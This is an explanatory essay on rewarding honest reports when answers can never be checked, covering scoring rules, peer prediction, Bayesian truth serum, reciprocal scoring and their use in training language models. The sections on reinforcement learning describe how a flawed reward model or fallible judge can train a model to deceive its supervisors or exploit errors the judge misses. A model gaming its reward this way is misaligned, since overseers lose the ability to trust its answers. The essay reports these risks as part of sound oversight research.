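# Eliciting honest answers when the truth will never be checked

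## Why an answer nobody will check is hard to reward

Elicitation without verification means getting people or models to report what they believe when there will be no correct answer to score their reports against. Economists have studied it since the early 2000s with paid respondents in mind. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 schemes for rewarding honest answers in this setting. AI researchers faced the same problem when they began training models on tasks that human supervisors struggle to grade.

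Three examples show the range of questions whose answers nobody will check. How many Americans would have died of COVID-19 in 2021 if the federal government had made face masks compulsory for three months in 2020? How many people will pandemics kill in the next century? Is the ninth step of a certain proof valid, when the person asking cannot follow the argument? The first two are taken almost word for word from *Reciprocal Scoring* by Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), who wanted forecasts that governments could use. The third is typical of scalable oversight, AI researchers' term for supervising models whose work is too hard for the supervisor.

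### How the truth goes missing

The mask question concerns a history that did not happen, so no later event will reveal its death toll. Adopting the policy would not have solved the problem either, because a policy's effect is the difference between the death tolls with and without it, and only one of them can be observed. Lehmann points out that policy-makers who rely on experts are usually in this position, because they get little evidence about the decision they did not take and so cannot check the advice against it.

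The outcome of the pandemic question comes too late to reward forecasters for accuracy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give slow feedback on accuracy as one reason why forecasting tournaments, which rank people by how well their predictions turn out, are poorly suited to this subject. The event can also destroy the reward. Lehmann imagines a manager who asks an employee for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. The employee can collect only if the firm survives, so her best answer is zero, whatever she thinks. An expert on catastrophic pandemics has much the same incentive.

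The proof step already has a correct answer, but the judge cannot recognise it. The same is true of many ordinary questions. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of a product whose owners alone know how often it breaks down. Similarly, only the volunteer in a drug trial knows whether she drank during it. With strong AI models, the judge lacks the skill to check the answer rather than access to private information. *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions complex code and scientific analyses that take supervisors too long to evaluate or are too difficult for them. In all these cases the judge can still give a verdict, so the designer of a reward has an outcome to use, which she does not have for the mask mandate. But that verdict may be wrong, and the answerer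 may know where.

Miller and colleagues also list a different kind of case, in which the outcome is soon known publicly but the person reporting controls it. For example, an admissions committee member who can effectively veto a candidate can always make her own negative rating come true.

### What a scoring rule does with an outcome

A proper scoring rule is a good way to reward honesty when an independent outcome arrives in time, which is what the other cases lack. Such a rule is a formula that scores a probability against the outcome so that reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write S(P, Q) for the expected score of a forecaster who reports P and believes Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when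 P = Q. Under a strictly proper rule, then, reporting anything other than her true belief lowers the forecaster's expected score.

The quadratic score is the easiest example. Let y be 1 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it does not, let q be the probability of rain that the forecaster reports, and charge her a penalty of (y − q)². Suppose she believes that the chance of rain is 0.7. If she reports 0.7, she will lose 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, so she expects to lose 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 0.9, she expects to lose 0.25. Claiming certainty raises the expected loss to 0.30. For any belief p the expected penalty works out as

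p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The report q appears only in the second term, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise.

The absolute penalty |y − q|, which Shalizi (2026) sets as an exercise in *Proper Scoring Rules*, looks just as reasonable but lacks this property. Under it, our forecaster would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 honestly but only 0.30 by reporting 1, so anyone who leans towards "yes" minimises their expected penalty by claiming certainty.

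The first term of the formula also gives the forecaster a reason to work. A forecaster who knows nothing and reports 0.5 expects a penalty of 0.25. If studying the weather charts for an afternoon would leave her justifiably 90% sure one way or the other, her expected penalty would drop to 0.09. Honesty is her best policy whatever other forecasters do, assuming she is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about the average payment. Lehmann concludes that whenever the truth is available, scoring rules or bets should replace schemes that compare people's answers.

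Without y, the penalty cannot be calculated. One option is to pay the same flat fee for every answer. The respondent then gains nothing by lying, but also gains nothing by thinking, which takes effort. In Lehmann's model, a respondent who cares only about the reward will not make any effort, however small, to find out more. Real people are often more generous. Miller and colleagues cite a large sample of eBay transactions from 1999 in which more than half drew feedback, although the information helped only other users. But generosity is a weak motive for spending a month on epidemiological modelling.

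The other option is to replace y with something else, such as a judge's verdict. The same algebra then applies to the substitute. Suppose the answerer believes with probability 0.7 that a step in a proof is valid, but thinks the judge has only a 0.4 chance of accepting it. An honest report of 0.7 now carries an expected penalty of 0.33, while a report of 0.4 carries one of 0.24, so she does best by forecasting the judge's verdict. A scoring rule elicits beliefs about whatever the designer scores the report against, so how useful a substitute is depends on how closely an answerer's expectations about it follow her beliefs about the truth.

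### Signals and equilibria

When the truth can't be checked, an obvious substitute is other people's answers. Using them makes the scoring a game, because each person's best answer then depends on what the others do. The theory of such games uses a few terms, which an example from Miller and colleagues illustrates.

A product is equally likely to be good or poor. Buyers of a good product have a pleasant experience 85% of the time, and buyers of a poor one 45% of the time. Each buyer's experience is her signal, the private evidence or judgement that an answerer holds and the designer wants reported. The buyers share a common prior, which means they start from the same probabilities and differ only in their signals, so two buyers with the same experience would draw the same conclusions. A buyer who had a pleasant experience puts the chance that the next buyer will have one too at about 71%,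 compared with about 54% for a buyer who had an unpleasant one.

Suppose the designer pays a dollar to any buyer whose rating matches the next buyer's. A buyer who had a bad experience and expects the next buyer to be honest has a 0.54 probability of matching if she writes "good" and 0.46 if she writes "bad", so she writes "good". A truthful equilibrium is one in which honest reporting is each answerer's best choice if all the others report honestly, so this scheme has none. It does have an uninformative equilibrium, in which everyone gives an answer unrelated to their signal and nobody gains by deviating alone. If every buyer writes "good" regardless of her experience, they all collect the dollar, and a buyer who switches to "bad" loses it. Similarly, forecasters who earn a prize for agreeing about the next century's pandemic deaths could all submit zero, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge.

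Miller and colleagues fix the first defect by scoring the prediction that a rating implies about the next rating, instead of paying for a match. Honesty then becomes a strict equilibrium, meaning that anyone who departs from it alone does worse. Under a flat fee, honesty is only a weak equilibrium, as is every other way of answering, because all answers pay the same.

The second defect is harder to fix. Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, showed that almost all schemes of this kind have equilibria in which the designer learns nothing. They also proved that no scheme can give people a strict incentive to be truthful without assumptions about either what the designer knows about the participants or how the participants' information is structured. The common prior is one such assumption, and probably the one that real people most clearly violate.

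### Honesty and accuracy

Honesty is reporting what one believes, and accuracy is believing what is true. The two are easy to confuse because scoring against a real outcome serves both. Shalizi separates them with an example of two forecasters, Alice and Babur, who predict a long series of similar events. Alice's probability is right and Babur's is wrong. Babur still expects his best score from reporting the probability he believes, so the scoring rule keeps him honest. He will score worse than Alice in the long run, and anyone who reads the scores can tell whom to trust.

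When outcomes are never checked, a scheme that rewards honesty does not also reward accuracy, or at least needs a separate argument to show that it does. If every epidemiologist on a panel has learned the same mistaken figure, a scheme that elicits honest answers perfectly will collect that figure from each of them, and their answers will agree very well. The theorems are likewise about honesty. For example, *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), which applies peer scoring to language models, defines an honest participant as one whose reported answer is the same as its private answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Users of language models generally want correct answers, so the gap between honesty and accuracy is at least as much of a problem for models as for people.

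### Paying a person and training a model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a procedure gives each one a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), describes the usual method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they train the first model to produce answers that get high ratings from the reward model.

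Preference training can also work directly on pairs of answers. The developer takes a better and a worse answer to the same question and adjusts the model to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. The label "better" can come from any source. Qiu and colleagues ask several models each question, rank the answers by a peer prediction score, and use the top and bottom answers as the pair, without a reference answer.

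Where a program can check the result, developers can reward correctness itself, and Lambert credits this newer kind of training with gains in the domains that allow it. Elsewhere the reward is at best a proxy for what the developer wants, and there is always a risk of optimising the proxy too hard, which Lambert calls over-optimisation. As with the proof step, human raters who miss a certain kind of error will prefer some answers that contain it. The reward model will learn their preference, and the trained model will produce more such answers. In the worst case that AISI describes, a flawed reward model trains a model to deceive its supervisors without anyone noticing.

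Payment gives a person a reason to answer well, whereas training changes the model itself. A paid forecaster reads the rules or a summary of them, works out what they imply, and decides how to answer. If she cannot see how her report affects her pay, the incentive is useless, and Lehmann considers this the main obstacle to using most of the published schemes. A model can be trained without any description of the rule. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward in reinforcement learning "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and that the trained agent will not in general come to value reward for its own sake. In Turner's example, a robot rewarded for putting litter in a bin becomes more disposed to put litter in bins, but it need not come to want the reward button. How far trained models actually pursue reward is an empirical question, and people disagree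 about the answer.

Because of this difference, an equilibrium theorem means something different for models than for people. For people, it means that nobody can expect to earn more by changing her answer. Qiu and colleagues use the same payments as a training signal, and the theorem then guarantees only local optimality, meaning that once the models answer honestly, small changes to how they answer do not raise the reward. It does not guarantee that training will make them honest in the first place. Training also responds to the scores the procedure actually gives, errors included, while a person responds to the scores she expects. If a judge keeps giving high scores to answers with a flaw it misses, training can push a model toward such answers, even if no paid expert would think of exploiting the judge's error.

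### Six substitutes for the truth

Six methods account for most of the work on this problem, and each replaces the missing outcome with something different. Peer prediction scores an answer by how well it helps predict other respondents' answers. Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, also asks respondents to predict one another's answers. It rewards accurate predictions, and it rewards answers that prove more common than the respondents collectively predicted. Reciprocal scoring rewards people whose forecasts come close to those of another group of skilled forecasters. A conditional market settles bets on the real outcome if a stated condition comes true, and otherwise refunds them.

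The other two methods come from AI research. In debate, two models argue against each other, and a judge weaker than the models decides which to reward. Consistency-based training teaches a model to make its own answers agree with one another, without outside labels of what is correct.

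## What the theorems on peer prediction and Bayesian truth serum guarantee

Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a designer asks each buyer whether it worked well for her. A buyer's honest answer is "yes" with probability 0.9 if the product is good and 0.6 if it is bad. All the buyers know these numbers, and nobody will ever test the product. A buyer whose honest answer is "yes" thinks the product is good with probability 0.6, so she thinks another buyer's honest answer will be "yes" with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78. A buyer whose honest answer is "no" thinks the product is good with probability 0.2, which lowers the probability she gives to another buyer's "yes" to 0.66.

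Both buyers expect the next buyer to be satisfied, but the one whose honest answer is "no" thinks it less likely. Peer prediction and Bayesian truth serum both use this difference to reward honest answers.

### Paying for agreement

The simplest scheme, output agreement, rewards two people when their answers match. Its best-known use is the ESP Game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish introduced in 2004. Two players see the same picture, type words that describe it, and score when both have typed the same word. Waggoner and Chen report that the game has collected labels for more than 100 million images. The designer doesn't need to know anything about the players, and the rule takes one sentence to explain.

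In the product example, it fails in the same way as paying for matching ratings did in the previous section. Someone whose honest answer is "no" has a 0.34 chance of a match if she tells the truth and a 0.66 chance if she says "yes".

Waggoner and Chen showed that such schemes elicit the best answer given common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. Here only the starting probabilities are common knowledge, and they favour "yes". In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture does better to type "lynx", because her partner probably cannot tell one lynx from another. This hardly matters for labelling pictures, but it matters a lot for consulting experts, since the designer is paying for what other people do not know.

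Output agreement can even lead two players to withhold an answer they are both sure of. In an example from Waggoner and Chen, two players must say whether a quantity has value A or value B, and in one possible state each has seen enough to be certain that it is B. But the first player does not know that the second is certain. She thinks there is a 0.58 probability that he still leans towards A, so she answers A to match him. He can work this out, so he answers A too.

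### Scoring the forecast inside the answer

The peer-prediction method of Miller and colleagues, published in 2005, keeps the same question but changes how answers are paid for. The designer knows the common prior, so he can work out what each answer implies about the next buyer. He treats "yes" as a forecast that a chosen peer will say "yes" with probability 0.78, and "no" as a forecast that the peer will say "yes" with probability 0.66. He then uses a proper scoring rule to score the forecast against the peer's actual answer.

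Take the quadratic penalty from the previous section and subtract it from 1, so that higher scores are better. A buyer who believes p and submits an implied forecast of q expects

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

A buyer whose honest answer is "no" puts the probability at 0.66. If she says "no", the last term is zero and her expected score is about 0.776. If she says "yes", the designer scores her on a forecast of 0.78, which lowers her expected score by (0.78 − 0.66)², or about 0.014. A buyer whose honest answer is "yes" lowers her expected score by the same amount if she says "no". Honesty is therefore each buyer's strictly best choice if the others are honest.

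The proof works for any strictly proper scoring rule. It requires the buyers' experiences to be informative about one another, so that two different experiences never lead to exactly the same forecast of a peer's answer. Miller and colleagues show that this condition fails only by numerical coincidence. Buyers do not have to do any of the arithmetic, but they have to trust the designer to do it correctly.

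The incentive is small, though. If the score is in dollars, a lie costs the buyer less than a cent and a half. A buyer who says "yes" without trying the product loses even less, about $0.0036 on average, because "yes" would have been her honest answer three times out of four. Miller and colleagues point out that the designer can multiply all the payments by a constant large enough to cover the effort of finding out, without removing the incentive for honesty. A large enough constant can also outweigh a conflict of interest, such as that of a restaurant owner's friend. But if a buyer values the effort of trying the product at ten cents, each point of the score has to be worth about $28. A "yes" then earns over $15 more when the peer agrees than when she does not. Risk-neutral buyers would not mind this variation. For everyone else, Miller and colleagues suggest averaging the score over many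 peers, or paying in lottery tickets, so that the score determines the chance of winning a fixed prize.

### When the designer has the wrong prior

The method depends on the figures 0.78 and 0.66 being right for every buyer. A fan of the brand might start out 90% sure that the product is good. After a bad experience, she still expects the next buyer to say "yes" with probability 0.81. That is closer to 0.78 than to 0.66, so the designer's payments encourage her to hide her bad experience.

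Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings and letting people report unusual beliefs separately. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, object that the first suggestion is circular. Peer prediction is needed only if raters would not be honest without an incentive, and in that case their past ratings are a poor basis for the prior.

Their solution is to ask each buyer to forecast another buyer's experience twice, once before she tries the product and once after, and to infer her own experience from the direction of the change. The brand fan's forecast would fall from 0.87 to 0.81, which shows that her signal was "no" even though both numbers are high. Buyers can hold any priors, and the designer does not need to know them. However, the scheme handles only two possible signals, and the first forecast must be collected before the buyer receives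 hers. A travel site can do this by asking a customer when she books and again after her stay, but a pollster usually meets people who have already formed their opinions.

A respondent may also know something about her peers that the designer leaves out of his calculation. Miller and colleagues imagine an economist on a mixed review panel who has a good idea of what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. If the designer asks only for her own view and scores it against one of theirs, she may shade her answer towards the one she expects from them. An employee who can guess the boss's opinion may do the same. Miller and colleagues suggest asking about each discipline's view separately, so that respondents can report any private knowledge that helps predict a peer's answer.

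### Everyone says "yes"

So far the buyers have assumed that their peers are honest. Suppose instead that everyone says "yes" regardless of her experience. The designer scores each buyer on a forecast of 0.78 that a peer will say "yes", which is now certain, so each buyer scores 1 − 0.22², or about 0.95. A buyer who says "no" instead scores 0.88. Everyone saying "yes" is therefore an uninformative equilibrium, and its score is higher than the average of about 0.82 for honesty. Everyone saying "no" is also an equilibrium, but each buyer scores only 0.56.

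The example would have the same problem with other numbers. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 proof by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings about schemes that ask two people one question with two possible answers and collect only their answers. Whenever such a scheme makes honesty an equilibrium, it also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. Shnayder and colleagues worry that such a scheme could teach people who would otherwise have been honest to misreport.

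Waggoner and Chen's proof shows why uninformative equilibria are so common. Without signals, people are playing an ordinary game in which they pick answers and collect payments. If the number of possible answers is finite, Nash's theorem guarantees that this game has an equilibrium. People who do have signals can ignore them and play the same equilibrium.

The proof that no scheme is truthful without assumptions is worrying for anyone who wants to consult specialists. If one expert is placed among peers who know nothing about the question, the peers' answers will be the same whatever she has found out. If the payment rule also does not use any knowledge of who knows what, then the answer that pays her best does not depend on what she has found out either.

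Miller and colleagues partly address collusion by having the designer charge each buyer the score of some other buyer, so that all the payments sum to zero. The buyers then cannot all gain by saying "yes" together, although they would still avoid the effort of trying the product. According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), a later change to the payments in the 2005 method makes honesty pay strictly more than any other equilibrium, but the designer still needs full knowledge of the prior.

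### Comparing answers across many questions

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found a way to do without that knowledge in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013). In their setting, people answer many similar questions, such as whether each image in a set is offensive, and decide how hard to try.

Suppose each buyer rates several products from the same stock, half of it good and half bad. The designer secretly picks one product that two buyers have both rated, and pays each of them 1 if their answers agree. He then compares the first buyer's answer about a second product with the second buyer's answer about a third, and subtracts 1 from each buyer's score if those agree. Honest buyers agree about the same product with probability 0.67 and about different products with probability 0.625, because "yes" is a common answer, so each has an expected score of 0.045.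 If everyone always says "yes", the answers agree in both comparisons and each buyer scores zero.

The subtraction also removes the "no" holder's temptation to say "yes". An answer's expected score is the chance that a peer gives it about the same product, minus the chance that a peer gives it about another product. For a "no" holder, "no" has an expected score of 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09, and "yes" has 0.66 − 0.75 = −0.09. "No" scores higher because, although she expects most peers to say "yes", she expects "no" to be more common for this product than for others.

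Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that when there are two possible answers, honesty earns more than any other way of turning signals into answers, except swapping the labels, which earns the same. The designer needs to know only that the buyers' signals are positively correlated, not any of the probabilities.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the plain agreement bonus can reward misreporting. Suppose students grade one another's essays from 1 to 5. A student who thinks an essay deserves a 5 also has reason to expect more 4s than usual from other graders, so a bonus for exact matches alone can make it worthwhile to report a 4 instead. Shnayder and colleagues proved that the simple extension of the scheme to more than two answers does not reward misreporting if each signal one person receives makes every other signal less likely than usual for a peer. Peer grades from a large online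 course platform did not satisfy that condition.

Their alternative, the correlated agreement mechanism, counts two answers as agreeing whenever they are positively correlated, so a 4 and a 5 might count as a match. No other behaviour then earns more than honesty, and answering without looking earns strictly less. However, some other strategies may tie with honesty. If 4 and 5 are positively correlated with the same grades, for instance, a student who reports every 5 as a 4 earns just as much. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) shows that honesty is strictly best if no two signals share the same pattern of positive and negative correlations. These guarantees need only two people and two tasks, but the designer has to know the pattern of correlations. Shnayder and colleagues also show how to estimate it from the answers when there are many tasks, but the guarantee is then only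 approximate.

All this relies on the questions being alike, because answers to the other questions are used to estimate how often people would agree by chance. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) adapts the mechanism to questions that differ, but the designer must supply the joint distribution of signals on the shared question and the distribution of signals on each of the others. These requirements are reasonable for a thousand steps of similar proofs, or a thousand products. It is much harder to see what batch of questions could include the death toll under a mask mandate that nobody adopted.

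### Correcting a peer's answer for its errors

The methods above pay a buyer according to how her report relates to her peers' reports. In *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, Liu and Chen (2018) aim for a payment that equals, on average, what a proper scoring rule would pay if the truth were known. With this payment, the designer can ask buyers directly for the probability that the product is good.

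Suppose for now that the designer knows how often a peer's answer is misleading. Let e₁ be the chance that a peer says "no" about a good product (0.1 in the example), and e₀ the chance that she says "yes" about a bad one (0.6). Write S₁ for the score that a buyer's forecast would earn if the product were known to be good, and S₀ for its score if the product were known to be bad. The designer pays

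[(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] / (1 − e₁ − e₀) if the peer says "yes", and

[(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁] / (1 − e₁ − e₀) if the peer says "no".

With the example's numbers, these payments are (0.4S₁ − 0.1S₀)/0.3 and (0.9S₀ − 0.6S₁)/0.3. If the product is good, the buyer gets the first payment with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, so the S₀ terms cancel and the expected payment is exactly S₁. If it is bad, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and the expected payment is S₀. The errors cancel on average, so honesty is best for the same reason as under an ordinary scoring rule.

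The peer's errors cancel only on average, over many payments. A buyer who reports 0.9 would normally score 0.99 if the product is good and 0.19 if it is bad. The corrected rule pays her either 1.26 or −1.41, depending on the peer's report. A less informative peer makes the rule's denominator smaller and the payments more variable, so the designer needs many payments before their average is reliable.

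In practice the designer doesn't know the error rates, so Liu and Chen estimate them from how often peers agree. Suppose that 60% of a large set of products are good (the estimation fails if exactly half are). With the same error rates as before, 78% of all answers will be "yes", two peers will both say "yes" about the same product 63% of the time, and three peers will do so about 52% of the time. If the designer knows that 60% of the products are good, the only error rates that fit all three frequencies are 0.1 and 0.6. If everyone always says "yes", the estimates are 0 and 1, the denominator is zero, and the designer knows to pay nothing.

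The resulting guarantee is stronger than an equilibrium, because with enough products and buyers, honesty is a buyer's best strategy whatever the others do. This holds as long as the others' answers carry some information and each buyer uses the same strategy for every question. Liu and Chen prove that no scheme could give this guarantee if buyers could vary their strategy from one question to the next.

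The weak point is the assumption that people's errors are independent of one another, given the truth. The calculation treats agreement beyond chance as evidence of accuracy, so the epidemiologists who had all learned the same mistaken figure could get very low estimated error rates.

### Bayesian truth serum

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) presents a method for a single question whose designer knows nothing about the respondents' prior. The method gets the missing information from the respondents, each of whom gives her own answer and predicts what share of people will give each answer.

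Let x̄ₖ be the share of respondents who give answer k, let ȳₖ be the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and let yₖ be the respondent's own prediction. Her score has two parts:

information score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ), where k is the answer she gave

prediction score = Σₖ x̄ₖ ln(yₖ / x̄ₖ), summed over all the answers

The prediction score is a slightly modified logarithmic scoring rule. It is never above zero, and a respondent maximises her expected score by predicting honestly. The information score is positive when her answer is more common than people predicted.

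Suppose a very large number of buyers answer honestly. Those who answer "yes" predict that 78% of buyers will say "yes" and 22% "no", while those who answer "no" predict 66% and 34%. The scores then depend on the kind of product.

| | Good product | Bad product |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who say "no" | 10% | 40% |
| Average prediction for "no" | 23% | 26% |
| Information score for "no" | −0.832 | 0.424 |
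| Buyers who say "yes" | 90% | 60% |
| Average prediction for "yes" | 77% | 73% |
| Information score for "yes" | 0.160 | −0.196 |

Someone whose honest answer is "no" thinks the product is bad with probability 0.8. Her expected score is 0.2 × (−0.832) + 0.8 × 0.424, or about 0.17, if she says "no", and about −0.12 if she says "yes". Someone whose honest answer is "yes" also does best by being honest, with an expected score of about 0.02, compared with −0.33 for saying "no".

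The buyer whose honest answer is "no" is sure that she is in the minority, but she loses no points for it, because the score compares the share of "no" answers with the share people predicted, not with one half. She expects 34% of buyers to say "no", and she knows that most buyers had a good experience and predict only 22%. Anyone who takes her own experience as evidence about other people's will expect her view to be more common than people with different views expect. So each respondent expects her honest answer to be more common than the average prediction, however rare it is.

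This reasoning holds only if there are many respondents who share a prior and draw the same conclusions from the same signal, though the designer need not know the prior. With three buyers, Prelec's finite version of the formula estimates the share of "yes" answers from a single other person, and smooths it to one third or two thirds to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Honest buyers predict 66% or 78%, so "yes" always looks less common than predicted and "no" always looks more common. A buyer whose honest answer is "yes" therefore expects an information score of −0.27 per comparison if she tells the truth and 0.47 if she lies. Witkowski and Parkes (2014) showed the same failure with different numbers in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*. They also note that the group size at which the method starts to work depends on the prior, which the designer does not know.

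Their repair works for any group of three or more. To score Ann's answer, the designer takes Bea's prediction of the share of "yes" answers and moves it up if Ann said "yes" or down by the same amount if Ann said "no". He uses the largest amount that would keep the result between 0% and 100% in both cases. If Bea predicted 66%, for example, the result is 100% if Ann said "yes" and 32% if she said "no". He then scores this "shadow" forecast against Carol's answer with the quadratic rule.

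Under the quadratic rule, Ann prefers whichever shadow forecast is closer to what she would believe if she knew Bea's experience as well as her own. The two forecasts are equally far above and below Bea's prediction, so Ann only has to know whether her belief would be above or below it. If Ann had a good experience, adding it to Bea's information can only raise the probability. If Bea predicted 66%, for instance, Ann's belief would be 68%. Ann therefore prefers the higher forecast, which she gets by saying "yes". The payments are never negative, but the method handles only two possible answers and still assumes a common prior.

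### Honest answers with the labels swapped

Suppose every buyer says the opposite of what she experienced and expects the others to do the same. Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme pays them the same as honest buyers, because two people who both swap their answers agree just as often as before. Bayesian truth serum also pays them the same as honest buyers if they swap their predictions too, since its formula treats all labels alike. Liu and Chen remark that even the mechanisms designed to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium leave at least one other equilibrium that pays as much.

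The designer also cannot detect the swap from the data alone. Suppose that half of a thousand products get about 90% "yes" answers and the other half about 60%. If the buyers are honest and the example's numbers hold, the first half are the good ones. But the answers would be the same if bad products disappointed 90% of their buyers, good products disappointed 60%, and everyone lied. Liu and Chen argue that telling such cases apart takes at least one bit of outside information, such as whether most of the products are good. Their method excludes an even split because neither type is then the majority. They suggest that the designer can make the split uneven by adding some products whose quality he already knows.

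The 2005 method can avoid this problem because its designer knows the prior, and therefore that "yes" should be the common answer. In the product example, swapping is not an equilibrium. If everyone else swapped, any buyer would expect few "yes" answers and would do best to say "no" whatever her experience.

I think people are unlikely to all swap "yes" and "no", since everyone defaults to the ordinary meaning of "yes".

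 The likelier danger is that people coordinate on something other than the truth.

### Truth as the cheapest way to coordinate

The economist Robin Hanson makes this objection in *Surprising Popularity*, a 2017 blog post about a relative of Prelec's score that picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. He argues that such methods work only if learning the truth is the easiest way for respondents to coordinate their answers. Strangers who are asked once, for little money, to name a state's capital will find it easiest to think about which city it is. But if the same people are asked every day, they can repeat yesterday's answer or agree to follow some signal that everyone can see and that has nothing to do with the question.

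The many-question schemes are open to this even though they defeat buyers who always say "yes". Suppose that half of the products have names beginning with a letter from A to M, and that buyers say "yes" to those and "no" to the rest. They always agree about the same product and agree about different products half the time, so they score 0.5, while honest buyers score 0.045. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which compare honesty only with other ways of using the intended signal. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge the gap and credit a 2016 paper by Alice Gao and colleagues with pointing it out.

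Bayesian truth serum gives a coordinated group less to gain. If everyone says "yes" and predicts that everyone will, both parts of the score are zero. Honest buyers in the example also average zero when the two parts carry equal weight, because their losses on prediction cancel their gains on information. Coordination would still spare them the work of finding out the true answer, and a large faction could profit at the expense of people outside it. Hanson expects respondents to look for the largest coalition that can coordinate on the same answer.

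Hanson also says that someone who knows from the detailed legal history that a different city is rightfully the capital would still do best to follow the usual records. A reader replied that the informed minority's answer will be surprisingly common and the majority's wrong answer will not, even if it is the most common. The reader is right under Prelec's score if peers are honest, for the same reason that the "no" holder gains by saying "no". But the reader takes that honesty for granted, and Hanson's main point is that peers may have something easier to do than answer honestly.

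Another reader's comment, reposted under the article, uses the question of whether homeopathy cures cancer to raise a different difficulty. Believers know that they are a minority, but other people may not realise how many believers there are. If 5% of respondents believe that it does and predict 5%, while the others predict 1%, the believers' answer is far more common than predicted and earns a high score. Everyone has answered honestly, but the respondents do not share a prior, and without a shared prior a surprisingly common answer need not be well informed.

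The practical replies to Hanson try to make coordination harder. Hanson suggests questioning random people at random times, in isolation and in unfamiliar wording, and choosing people who learned about the topic in different ways. Miller and colleagues would pick each person's peer at random after the answers are in, look for suspicious patterns, and occasionally call in an outside expert. Waggoner and Chen discuss adding a trusted participant who always plays the good equilibrium. One such participant might be enough for a thousand games if nobody knows which game she is in. The outside expert and the trusted participant both add information from outside the respondents' reports, as do the random checks against the truth that Gao and colleagues recommend.

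How much of this is needed depends on who is answering. Strangers who rate a product once have little chance or reason to coordinate. By contrast, Hanson points out that people usually put standard questions to standard experts who are in close touch with one another. A standing panel on pandemic risk would fit that description.

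## Reciprocal scoring and markets that settle on their own last forecast

Output agreement fails when a respondent knows something that her peer probably does not. Reciprocal scoring and self-resolving prediction markets also pay people for coming close to someone else's answer, but their designers choose someone who should be well informed. In reciprocal scoring, forecasters predict the typical forecast of a group of people with excellent track records. In a self-resolving market, they predict the last forecast, which comes from a person who has seen all the earlier ones. Both methods work with a single question, so unlike the many-question schemes, they could be used to forecast the death toll under a mask mandate.

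### Predicting the other team

Karger and colleagues start with forecasters who have done well on questions with known answers. The organiser splits them into two groups, and forecasters may share what they find within their own group but not with the other. Each forecaster earns more the closer her forecast is to the other group's median forecast. The argument for honesty is that careful, skilled people who study the same question should end up near the truth, so a forecaster can best predict their answer by studying the question carefully herself.

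Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other could all give an answer that took no thought. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can write 0 without thinking, find a figure of 100 million with a quick web search, or arrive at 500 million after serious modelling. They win a large prize if all three answers match, and nothing otherwise. Everyone writing 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone writing 100 million or 500 million.

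Karger and colleagues rule out the two equilibria that take less effort by assuming that Anna always does the modelling. Bob and Charlie know that at least one forecaster will do it, though they need not know who, and they believe that anyone who does will reach the same figure. They can therefore win the prize only by doing the modelling too. The same holds with a hundred or a million forecasters.

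That argument depends on a prize that requires everyone to agree, but in practice Karger and colleagues recommend scoring forecasters against the other group's median. Suppose each group has twelve members and everyone writes 100 million except Anna, who writes 500 million. Her answer does not change her group's median, so everyone else in both groups still does best with 100 million. The median rule excludes the lazy equilibrium only if forecasters know that more than half of at least one group will make the effort. The method therefore depends heavily on whom the organiser recruits.

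### Bias, private knowledge, laziness and collusion

Karger and colleagues discuss four reasons why forecasters might still not give honest, careful answers, and suggest remedies for each.

A forecaster who suspects that the others are too optimistic about pandemics, for example, does best to make her own forecast more optimistic than her beliefs. The remedy is to recruit people with accurate track records on a wide range of subjects. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a 2021 blog post about the method, points out that their skill also has to be common knowledge, because a good forecaster who expects weak forecasters in the other group will predict the poor answer she expects from them. Track records can only come from questions that somebody eventually checked, so they are weaker evidence of accuracy about the next century than about next year's elections.

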